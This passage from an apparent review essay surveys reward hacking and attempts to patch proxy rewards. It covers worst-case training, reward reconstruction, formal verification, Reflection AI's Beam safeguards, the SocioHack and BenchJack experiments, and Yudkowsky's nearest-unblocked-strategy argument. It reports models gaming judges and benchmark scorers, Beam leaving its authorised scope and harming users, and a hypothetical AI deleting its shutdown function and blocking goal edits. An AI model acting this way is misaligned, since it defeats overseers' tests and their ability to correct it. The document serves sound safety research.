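| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the reference policy in all five environments. The chi-squared penalty did better in three of them, but in the pandemic simulation its policy did worse than the reference, which is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared penalty because its designers had set its strength using the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do.

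The results are weaker on worst-case performance, the measure the method is designed to improve. The reference policy scores zero in the worst case, since its G and χ² are both zero. In the searches that Liu and colleagues report for four of the environments, every policy produced by worst-case training scored below zero. In the glucose simulation, the chosen policy scored −1.7, compared with −255 for the chi-squared penalty, though the search tried only a narrow range of penalty strengths. The method greatly reduced the possible loss but never guaranteed a gain. An exact solution would have scored at least zero, because copying the reference policy is always an option, so the training evidently did not fully optimise its objective.

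The method also depends heavily on r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The only policies that beat the reference on the true reward were those trained at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic simulation, and at 0.7 or above in the pandemic and glucose simulations. To choose r, they looked for the policy with the best worst-case return. This is a questionable method because a higher r shrinks the set of rewards considered, which usually improves the worst case even if the policy is no better.

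They also suggest estimating r from a sample of states and actions for which someone supplies the true reward. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. In the traffic simulation, a designer with that interval couldn't have told whether to train at 0.4, which worked, or 0.5, which didn't.

Two further gaps resemble the problem of the forgotten lava. Like the chi-squared penalty, the method guarantees nothing where the reference policy never goes. The trained policies sometimes went there, and the worst-case scores exclude those runs. The researchers detected such visits with a classifier that learned to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and they suspect it missed rare visits.

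The other gap appears in a version of the method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The weights of the worst-case reward then show which features a policy might be neglecting, and restricting the set of possible rewards also makes the method less cautious. But the restricted set may exclude the true reward. The policy performed worse when Liu and colleagues tested it against rewards that included features absent from its training. It still earned the best true reward of any method in the pandemic simulation, although it was trained without the political cost.

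### Searching for flaws

A designer can also look for a proxy's loopholes directly. In adversarial training, an attacker model learns to produce bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developers label these outputs as bad, retrain the reward model with them, and run the attacker again on the new version. Unlike methods that are cautious about all unfamiliar outputs, this lowers the scores only of outputs that resemble a known failure.

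The method needs an independent judge of whether an output is bad, such as a person or a stronger model. Without one, it is unclear whether a strange answer with a high score exploits a loophole or is a good idea. The method also needs an attacker about as capable as the policy that will later train on the reward, since a weaker one may miss loopholes that the policy finds.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a model after training to find what it has learned to pursue. The method requires only samples of the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. When a policy trains with a KL penalty, the best possible policy makes high-reward answers more likely by a predictable amount. If training has made one answer 20 times as likely as before and another only twice as likely, the first answer must have had the higher reward, by an amount proportional to log 10.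 A network learns to estimate this reward by picking out the trained model's answer from a group in which the original model wrote all the others.

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the estimated reward into a sum of contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The researchers supply some answers they already know are hacks. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on those answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. They then leave the flagged features out of the sum to get a cleaned reward for further training. A harsher version subtracts the flagged features' contributions, so an answer loses reward for relying on them.

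Beigi and colleagues tried this on three kinds of hacking: exploiting an artificial proxy, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. Their reconstructed reward correlated at 0.89 with the training reward, and the flagged features identified hacked outputs with more than 90 percent precision. Further training reduced hacking and kept the model's capabilities within 3 percent of the original.

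These results make the method a promising way to repair a known fault. A developer who has noticed that a model pads its answers can find the features responsible and remove them without weakening everything else. But a hack that nobody has recognised won't be among the examples, so its features will probably remain in the cleaned reward. The reconstruction is also still a proxy. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a policy trained on the cleaned reward may exploit errors in that fifth.

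### Verifiers and proofs

Verifiers avoid some of the errors of learned reward models, but often because they check less. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards for a correct final answer don't depend on how the policy reached it. A lucky guess followed by invented reasoning earns the same score as a careful derivation, so training can encourage guessing. A policy might also interfere with the tests, logs or tools that the verifier relies on, and improving the rule that compares answers won't help with that.

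Proof assistants, such as Lean, are the strongest verifiers available. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in an exact language, and a small core program checks every step against fixed rules. A designer can fix a theorem and reward any proof of it that passes. Anything that earns the reward will then be a real proof, however hard the policy searches, unless the core program has a bug or the proof relies on an assumption the designer didn't allow. For this narrow task, the proxy reward is very close to globally robust.

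The check establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the designer wanted. Suppose the designer wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and its proof is valid. The designer can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions define sorting, so a proof of both settles everything except the program's speed and memory use.

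It is hard to imagine a comparable definition of a helpful answer or a well-run power grid. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the informal one in a small detail, or rest on contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. If the policy writes the formal statement as well as the proof, it can also earn its reward by stating an easier problem than the one it was given. Somebody therefore has to check informally that the formal statement matches the original problem.

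In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof to AI systems that act in the world. In their framework, a world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. When the proof can't rule out harm, it can set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

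This requires less than specifying the complete true reward, because the specification only has to exclude unacceptable effects. The system can pursue a cruder reward within those limits. A grid controller, for example, might minimise cost while a proof guarantees that no line carries more current than it can bear. If the cost estimate is slightly wrong, the operator loses some money, but the lines are still safe.

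Andrew Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not to the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve biology and society, which nobody can model nearly accurately enough. A proof that a grid controller never overloads a simulated line applies to the real line only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. A proof that a chatbot never harms anyone would need a model of the people who talk to it.

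Supporters can answer that a conditional guarantee is still valuable because it forces the designer to state assumptions that others can inspect. That seems right for narrow systems where engineers understand the physics well. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that a planner can exploit errors in its world model, so strong optimisation makes an inaccurate model more dangerous. Guaranteed safe AI therefore relies less on a perfect reward but requires a very good world model.

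### What one developer builds in

Developers of commercial models can't wait for a complete specification, so they combine several imperfect checks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, an open-weight model for coding, reasoning and office work. The company started with several million candidate tasks for reinforcement learning and kept nearly one million. A task qualified only if its reward had "zero noise", meaning that only a real solution would earn the reward and the same answer would always get the same score.

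For tasks such as repairing or extending software, models first reviewed the problem statement and the tests. In one round of review, three separate model calls assessed each criterion, and one valid objection was enough to reject the task. Two AI judges then looked for opposite faults in the tests. One tried to write a reasonable solution that the tests would wrongly reject. The other listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, so that the tests couldn't influence the list, and then tried to write a wrong or incomplete solution that would pass.

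For command-line tasks, Reflection AI required the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing to earn zero in all five. An adversarial agent with a list of known kinds of hack then tried to earn full reward without solving the task. Reflection AI removed every task on which the agent succeeded.

Reports and spreadsheets were harder to score because no simple test measures their quality. Reflection AI used an AI judge with a detailed list of criteria, and attacked the criteria before training, with some attackers able to see them and others not. One judge scored the attackers' work against the criteria, and another separately assessed whether the work served its purpose. When the two judges disagreed, the criteria probably had a loophole. This resembles an ensemble, but the judges assess different things, so they may be less likely to share a mistake.

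The judge was inconsistent even about exact answers, such as whether to accept 3.51 metres per second when the expected answer to a physics question was 3.5. Reflection AI therefore rewrote questions to state the units, the precision and any constants. It also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing, and limited the length of answers so that a policy couldn't be marked correct by listing several possible answers.

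Other safeguards operated during training. For software tasks, a separate environment tested the policy's code, so the policy couldn't carry over changes that would interfere with the tests. When a solution passed, another model checked it for signs of reward hacking and could reduce its reward to zero.

Some reward hacks still occurred. Reflection AI at first used a five-level reward for factual questions, which ranked a confident correct answer above a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The company replaced the five levels with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than an even chance of being right. Similarly, when only a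 program checked whether answers followed formatting instructions, the policy followed them but avoided the actual request, so the company added a judge to confirm that the answer addressed the request.

The size of the training run makes such discoveries likely. Suppose every task has the same loophole, and an average of one in 10,000 attempts finds it. An attacker that tries 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. Beam's training generated more than 100 million attempts, so the policy would find the loophole about 10,000 times and could learn to exploit it. Reflection AI kept examining the policy's attempts and removed tasks when it saw new hacks, so much of the hardening happened after optimisation had begun.

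Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, then put the finished model in situations where it could complete a task honestly or by crossing a stated line. Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 episodes. In three situations where a shortcut would harm other users of a shared service, it took the shortcut in 1, 3 and 3 of 5 episodes. In a security exercise, it left the authorised scope in 0 of 5 episodes when it could finish within the rules, and in 4 of 5 when it could not.

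These samples are small. A model that broke the rules 45 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of not breaking them in any of five episodes. The report also gives no results for a version of Beam trained without the safeguards, so the test can't show how much they helped. It does show that even after carefully filtered training, a model can take a forbidden route when the permitted one is closed. Reflection AI tried to keep impossible questions out of training because they can encourage hacking, but users will sometimes ask for things that can't be done within the rules.

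## Does closing loopholes one at a time come to an end?

During Beam's training, Reflection AI was still finding hacks and removing the tasks that allowed them. This work eventually ends if a task has a limited number of loopholes, but it may never end if closing one loophole only leads the policy to a similar one.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the former technical explainer website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that designers should expect the second outcome. When an optimiser ranks X highest and its designer penalises X, the optimiser may next choose whatever is most similar to X and escapes the penalty.

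Suppose an exploit scores 10, variants of it score one point less for each step away from the original, and honest work scores 6. A patch that forbids everything within one step still allows a variant slightly more than one step away, which scores almost 9. The system returns to honest work only when the patches cover everything within four steps.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy, as measured by the state of their brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. After its programmers make it more capable, it works out that heroin would produce more happiness than jokes and plans to give people the drug. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 for doing so.

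The argument's first premise is that the AI chooses actions for their results. It chose heroin because heroin leads to happiness, so anything else with the same effect would also work, and it turns to cocaine. Once the programmers have penalised every prohibited drug, it starts planning research into a new one that isn't on their list.

The next premise is that the world is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every way of changing a brain. When the programmers penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to force the drugs on them. When they penalise that too, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

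The last premise is that the programmers have no exact definition of what they value. A chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden moves, because the rules define checkmate and a good enough search will find moves that lead to it. The happiness AI has no such definition, so after each patch it still has the wrong goal.

After the programmers add a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goal. Soon afterwards it finds that it can alter brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. Yudkowsky makes generous assumptions about the programmers in this story. Until the last step, they see every bad plan before the AI acts on it and can correct the goal.

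In the story, some of the AI's new plans are responses to a patch, but others appear because the AI has become more capable and can consider more options. If its options had stayed the same, the programmers might have run out of things to forbid.

One commenter on the page objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design looks doomed. The commenter thought people would instead build systems that don't maximise any explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative, an agent that does what a human would approve of, would probably turn out to maximise something too once somebody worked out the details. The objection seems right about the pure maximiser in the story. But developers do combine rewards with penalties for known hacks, as Xiaomi and Reflection AI did, and reinforcement learning searches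 for whatever scores well under that combination.

An early example from a real program is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb and which designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes his account. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders, away from the battle. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules allowed this, but players had only ever done it in desperation. The directors made swapping slower from 1982 onwards. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

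### What "patch-resistant" means

In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, Yudkowsky calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes would fail to resolve it and would only make it reappear somewhere else. Such a difficulty may still be solvable. The label is relative to current knowledge, so a difficulty can lose it when somebody finds a better method.

His historical example is a burglar alarm. Early AI researchers wanted programs to infer that a ringing alarm probably means a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake, which can also set it off. The logic they used had no compact way to express how one cause makes another less likely, so they kept adding special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities directly, handle all these cases the same way. Someone who calls reward hacking patch-resistant may likewise believe that there is a general solution nobody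 has found yet.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why patching might not remove a difficulty. One is that the right goal is complicated, while each patched goal is still simple. The outcome that scores highest on a patched goal is therefore unlikely to be one the designer wants, and another patch only replaces it with a different strange extreme.

Patching can also go on without end because some actions help with almost any goal. Suppose the designer of a self-modifying AI writes a shutdown function. The AI can achieve more if nobody shuts it down, so it deletes the function. The designer adds a penalty for deleting or blocking the function, and the AI writes a new function that restarts it after a shutdown. The designer then penalises running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a second system to carry on its work. None of these patches removes the AI's incentive to keep working.

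### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, suggested a way to end this repeated patching in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. The designer forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. After another patch it breaks a red one, and so on through other colours. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat these patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases.

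Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light. Armstrong hoped that a system might use the same ability to generalise much further, inferring from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey orders from drunk people" that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples could be rich enough for that.

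For this to work, the system needs concepts that can express the intended rule. A robot that represents objects only by colour can't learn a rule about vases. The patches must also be varied enough to rule out narrower rules, and the system has to favour the intended rule over any others that fit the patches.

Commenters disagreed about this last requirement. One pointed out that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple, smooth rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" fits all the evidence and is much simpler than an account of what they want. Armstrong similarly worried that the system would learn to manipulate the human.

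Yudkowsky doubts that a set of labelled examples could cover everything people care about. He compares the problem to the word "poisonous", which sounds simple but applies to an extremely irregular set of molecules. His objection is strong against a system that has to learn what people care about from patches alone, but weaker if the system has already learned it in pretraining.

The learned rule is still a proxy, and an optimiser can exploit its errors. Learning from patches therefore helps most when the rule is accurate around the loopholes the optimiser can reach.

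Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he didn't really agree with the post any more, but he kept working on generalisation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, argues that alignment requires the ability to take a concept or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It presents this as the way to deal with concepts that shift as the world changes.

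There is some evidence that penalising a model for hacking on one task can reduce its hacking on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that tended to hack its reward, and penalised each hack they detected. As they increased the penalty, the model's hacking rate also fell on two coding benchmarks outside the training task, from 0.38 to 0.15 on one and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other. The model still hacked sometimes on both benchmarks, and the penalties depended on a reliable signal of when it had hacked.

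### What happens to the things a designer leaves out

Yudkowsky's argument has a rough mathematical counterpart, which also offers some hope for patching. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The person can include only some of the attributes in the proxy reward, which a robot then optimises for as long as it runs.

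They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower one a little further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards.

This needn't be a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. Two conditions have to hold for the loss to be arbitrarily large whatever incomplete proxy the person chooses. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse for the person, so that gains in one attribute can't keep making up for losses in another. (Formally, for any level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.) Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

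To see how much the second condition matters, suppose there are four attributes, an attribute at level s contributes 1 − e^(−s) to true value, and the four levels can't add up to more than zero. Each attribute can then add at most 1 to true value, but the loss grows rapidly as its level falls below zero. The best state has every attribute at zero and a total true value of 0. Optimising a proxy that rewards three attributes equally and ignores the fourth will push the fourth down to its floor. If the floor is −1, the total true value is about −0.9. If the floor is −5, it is about −145.

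### Four attributes, patched one at a time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users' attention and screen space are limited. We also assume that no attribute can fall below zero, and that before optimisation begins, revenue and engagement are at 1 while diversity and well-being are at 7. The starting value is then 16, and the best possible value is 20, with all four at 5.

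Suppose the designers first reward revenue alone, let the system optimise fully, see which attributes have fallen to zero, and add one of them to the reward. They repeat this until the reward covers every attribute. When the reward covers n attributes equally, each of those ends up at 10/√n and the rest at zero, so the true value is 10√n.

| Attributes rewarded | Level of each | True value | Below the best |
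|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue, engagement | 7.1 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| Revenue, engagement, diversity | 5.8 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| All four | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The sequence ends after three patches because there were only three omissions. In the first two rounds, the outcome is worse than if nobody had run the system. If each round delivers its final value for a year before the designers patch the reward function, the total shortfall is about 18.5, or nearly a year's worth of the best possible value.

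Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the designers can never list every attribute, which seems realistic for something as hard to measure as well-being. Patching then stops at a value of 17.3, with well-being at zero. That is still better than the starting value of 16, but only because zero is a mild floor in this example. With a floor like the −5 above, leaving out one attribute would be disastrous.

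### Changing the proxy instead of completing it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designers don't need a complete list if they can change the proxy often enough. At each update, they work out how much true value a small increase in each attribute would add relative to the resources it would use, then reward the attributes with the highest ratio. In the example, the ratio starts out seven times as high for revenue and engagement as for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources towards the first two is an improvement even though the proxy ignores the others.

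Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true value, provided the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so lets it raise a rewarded one. Otherwise, the robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also move slowly relative to how often its goal is updated, and it must not interfere with the designers' ability to change that goal. The proofs further assume that true value has diminishing or constant returns and that resource limits have a similarly regular shape.

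The guarantee can stop holding before the designers reach the best state. Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement entirely at the expense of diversity. True value climbs from 16 to 19.4, when revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4.1 and well-being is still at 7. Rewarding any two of those three might now only take resources from the third, so the designers can no longer be sure of an improvement.

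They can do better if the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged. At each update, they reward only the attributes with the highest and lowest ratios. Starting again from 16, they first reward revenue and diversity, which move from 1 and 7 to 5 each and bring the total to 18. They then reward engagement and well-being, and the total reaches 20. Two updates are enough, true value never falls, and the proxy never covers more than two attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem.

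The model assumes that the designers can see the whole state of the world and know how much each attribute matters, so their only difficulty is fitting that knowledge into the reward. This assumption is optimistic, because designers who can't measure well-being may not notice that it is falling. The result is consistent with Yudkowsky's story, in which patching fails for good only once the AI can prevent its programmers from correcting it. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the designers keep control.

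### When the policy stops changing

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives conditions under which a designer who sees no new hacks is partly justified in concluding that the patching is finished. Its method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy. It learns a correction from these comparisons, adds it to the original reward, and repeats. When the reward has ranked two runs wrongly, the correction is biased towards lowering the worse run's score, because a loophole is usually behaviour that the reward scores too highly.

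The paper proves that if the best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The comparisons already include this policy's runs, and the repaired reward agrees with all of them. If the reference policy's runs had been better, the reward would have scored them higher, and a different policy would have been best. The proof requires error-free comparisons between every possible run of one policy and every possible run of the other, made by someone who judges each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best available.

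The theorem doesn't prove that the policy will ever stop changing, and its guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. In experiments with simulated comparisons, the method beat the reference policy on all four tasks. Training policies for longer on the repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In the glucose simulation, it eventually made performance worse, because a reward that had seemed fully repaired still had errors that more optimisation could exploit.

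### What decides whether patching ends

A lot depends on how many loopholes there are and how many each patch removes. Suppose a task has 1,000 loopholes. If each patch closes one, the designer needs 1,000 patches. If each patch closes a fifth of those that remain, fewer than one is left after 31. But if the system also becomes able to exploit ten new loopholes between patches, the number settles at around 50 and never reaches zero. With one loophole closed per patch, it would keep growing. (All these numbers are invented, and a real designer would care about the harm each loophole does as well as the count.)

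The relevant loopholes may be few. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that correcting the reward for only a handful of situations may be enough to restore the best behaviour, even when the original reward produces a very bad policy. The happiness AI suggests that broad goals in the real world have many loopholes, although it is a thought experiment.

Whether a patch removes a whole class of loopholes depends on what it changes. Reflection AI tested its model's code in a separate environment, which blocked every hack that works by carrying a modified environment into the tests, including hacks nobody had thought of. A rule against editing one particular test file would have blocked only edits to that file. Many of the patches in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* were narrower in this way, forbidding the visible form of an exploit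 but leaving its mechanism intact. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend moving beyond ad hoc behavioural patches by using richer reward signals, limits on how far the policy can move, and evaluators that change along with the policy.

The hardest condition to meet is that the system's options stop growing. A developer who trains one model on one fixed task may run out of loopholes to close. But Arbital warns that a design that had to be patched until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher level, because the more capable system considers strategies that the patches never had to exclude. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that an AI choose only from kinds of strategy its designers have approved, rather than from everything they haven't forbidden. The happiness AI could then tell jokes and take out the rubbish, but it couldn't use a new drug, even one its designers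 had never thought of. The same restriction would also rule out a new treatment for depression until somebody approved it.

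## What do experiments on repeated patching show?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on repeated correction, in which agents learned to play Atari games without seeing the score. People compared short clips of an agent's play, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained against that reward model. New clips came from the agent's latest behaviour, so each batch of labels could correct errors that the agent had just begun to exploit.

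To test whether the fresh labels mattered, the researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start. In this comparison, a program that knew the real score supplied the labels. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and could keep up the same rally indefinitely. A beginner misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so a reward model trained only on early clips may learn that misses are bad without learning that winning points is good. Collecting labels throughout training reduced the problem because the labeller could compare an endless rally with a winning shot.

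Researchers still disagree about how often people would have to supply such labels. Pong is also an easy case, because the player can only move a bat up and down and anyone can see who won the point.

### Patching simulated laws

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tested patching where the options are much harder to list. Its test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before reforms closed known loopholes, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets. Another 20 use invented rules with planted loopholes. The last 20 move the invented rules to fictional settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

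In each round, a language model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far. It then writes six plans in ordinary prose. A second model, the simulator, matches each plan to actions on a hidden list, works out their effects and adds up the points. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns

It receives 1 if it beats the best score so far, or 0.5 if it doesn't, plus its rank within the group on a scale from 0 to 1.

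Training then makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely. Each successful exploit leads to a new written rule before the next round begins. A standard run has ten rounds and produces 60 plans in total. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, but the bonus for beating the record encourages it to keep trying new strategies.

In the historical systems, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61.25 percent of the loopholes that real reforms later closed. About 91 percent of the strategies it found matched one of those reforms. The table compares the percentage of known loopholes it found with the percentages found by three methods that used the same number of plans but didn't train the model.

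| Method | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no patches | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Much of the 61.25 percent therefore doesn't depend on training or patching. The untrained model found more than half of the historical loopholes by writing 60 plans, and it may have read about many of them, since all are public. It also did better than the trained model in the fictional systems. But some of what training taught did carry over to the fictional systems. The best version of a model trained only on the historical systems found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the fictional ones.

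The scoring may also give broad plans too much credit. One plan for buying airline tickets combined several familiar ways of avoiding high fares, so it matched nine of the ten historical reforms and could count as nine discoveries.

To test whether harsher penalties would help, the researchers multiplied every negative score by a factor between 0 and 20 and left the positive scores unchanged. In the social media system, for example, the penalty for a suspended account is normally 100 points, so at the highest setting it is 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found, probably because they applied to bad outcomes such as suspension, which a plan can avoid by staying within the letter of the rules.

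Limits on training didn't help much either. With no added defence, the model found 70 percent of the known loopholes in three of the historical systems. A KL penalty left the figure between 67 and 73 percent, depending on the penalty's strength. Making the model's plans less varied lowered the figure to 57 percent, the best result of any defence, but this also narrows the search for legitimate strategies.

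### A hundred rounds of new rules

To see whether patching would eventually finish, the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems.

| System | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with best score | Pass rate in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
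| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Scores tended to peak early, but the total number of loopholes kept rising over the 100 rounds. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but scored lower. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the model adapted its plans to the wording of the patches and kept the underlying exploit.

The paper attributes this to the narrowness of the patches. Suppose a platform rewards an account for each view, and somebody inflates the count with newly created accounts. If the platform stops counting views from new accounts, that person can use old accounts instead, and the platform still rewards fake views. Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this pattern.

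The paper concludes that finding and patching loopholes doesn't settle down, but the pass rates in the last column of the table complicate this. The pass rate appears to be the share of plans that complied with every patch, and in four systems it had fallen to zero. (The 17 percent for airline tickets would be one plan in six.) The patches may finally have blocked the model's exploits, at least in that round, or they may have become so restrictive that even an honest plan would have broken one of them. The pass rate doesn't show which. The falling scores also suggest that later loopholes were worth less than earlier ones, which matters to a designer who cares more about harm than about the number of loopholes.

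The drug patent system can be compared with real legislation because it is based on an American law that governs when cheaper generic drugs can enter the market. The model's first exploit led to a patch that limited a brand-name company to a single 30-month delay, a reform Congress passed in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled proposals that were still only bills in 2026. Legislators have been patching this law for over twenty years and haven't finished. However, this is one selected case, and the model may have known the history.

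SocioHack's main weakness is that a single model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated each plan's effects, scored them, wrote the patches and judged which historical loopholes the plans matched. The judging seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with human annotators' final verdicts on 93 of 100 cases, while two annotators working separately agreed with each other on 83. People also accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's judgments about which actions a plan involved.

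The quality of the patches is a bigger concern. The experiment didn't test human review, and an experienced lawyer who understood why an exploit worked might have blocked the whole mechanism at once. It also didn't test changing the scoring system when a loophole appeared. The results are therefore evidence about adding model-written rules to a flawed objective, and weaker evidence about repairing the objective.

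Loopholes are also harder to find without a list of known ones. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own discoveries, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative, so a designer who relied on that review would have left most of them unpatched.

### Patching benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined loopholes in benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a program that scores the answers. The experiments didn't train a policy, but a benchmark's scoring program does the same job as a verifier and can have the same flaws.

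The BenchJack system directs a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then checks for eight kinds of flaw and tries to build an exploit that earns the highest possible score without doing any of the work. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

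The researchers used BenchJack to audit ten popular benchmarks for tasks such as writing software, browsing the web and operating a desktop computer. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Some benchmarks left the answers where the agent could read them. Others ran text supplied by the agent as if it were part of the scoring program, or relied on test results that the agent could alter. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task, so a single design mistake could matter more than many minor bugs.

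A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws. Almost all of the original exploits failed when the researchers ran them again. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks for new exploits, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two well-known benchmarks for coding and command-line work, were still highly vulnerable.

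The four that improved were SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers credit good design, including strong separation between the agent and the evaluator, scoring by fixed rules, and answers in a structured format. In some of the weaker benchmarks, the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, so blocking one way to interfere with the results left others open. The researchers concluded that this kind of flaw required a redesign.

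The researchers continued with the four better-designed benchmarks for three rounds of patching and fresh attacks. The share of hackable tasks fell in each round and ended below 10 percent on all four benchmarks, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

This is the best evidence that a patching loop can finish quickly, but the researchers chose these benchmarks because they had held up after the first patch, so three rounds might not fix a typical benchmark. A hack rate of zero means only that Claude Code found no exploit. Because it did both the attacking and the patching, a flaw it tends to overlook could survive every round. The hack rate also doesn't show whether correct solutions still pass.

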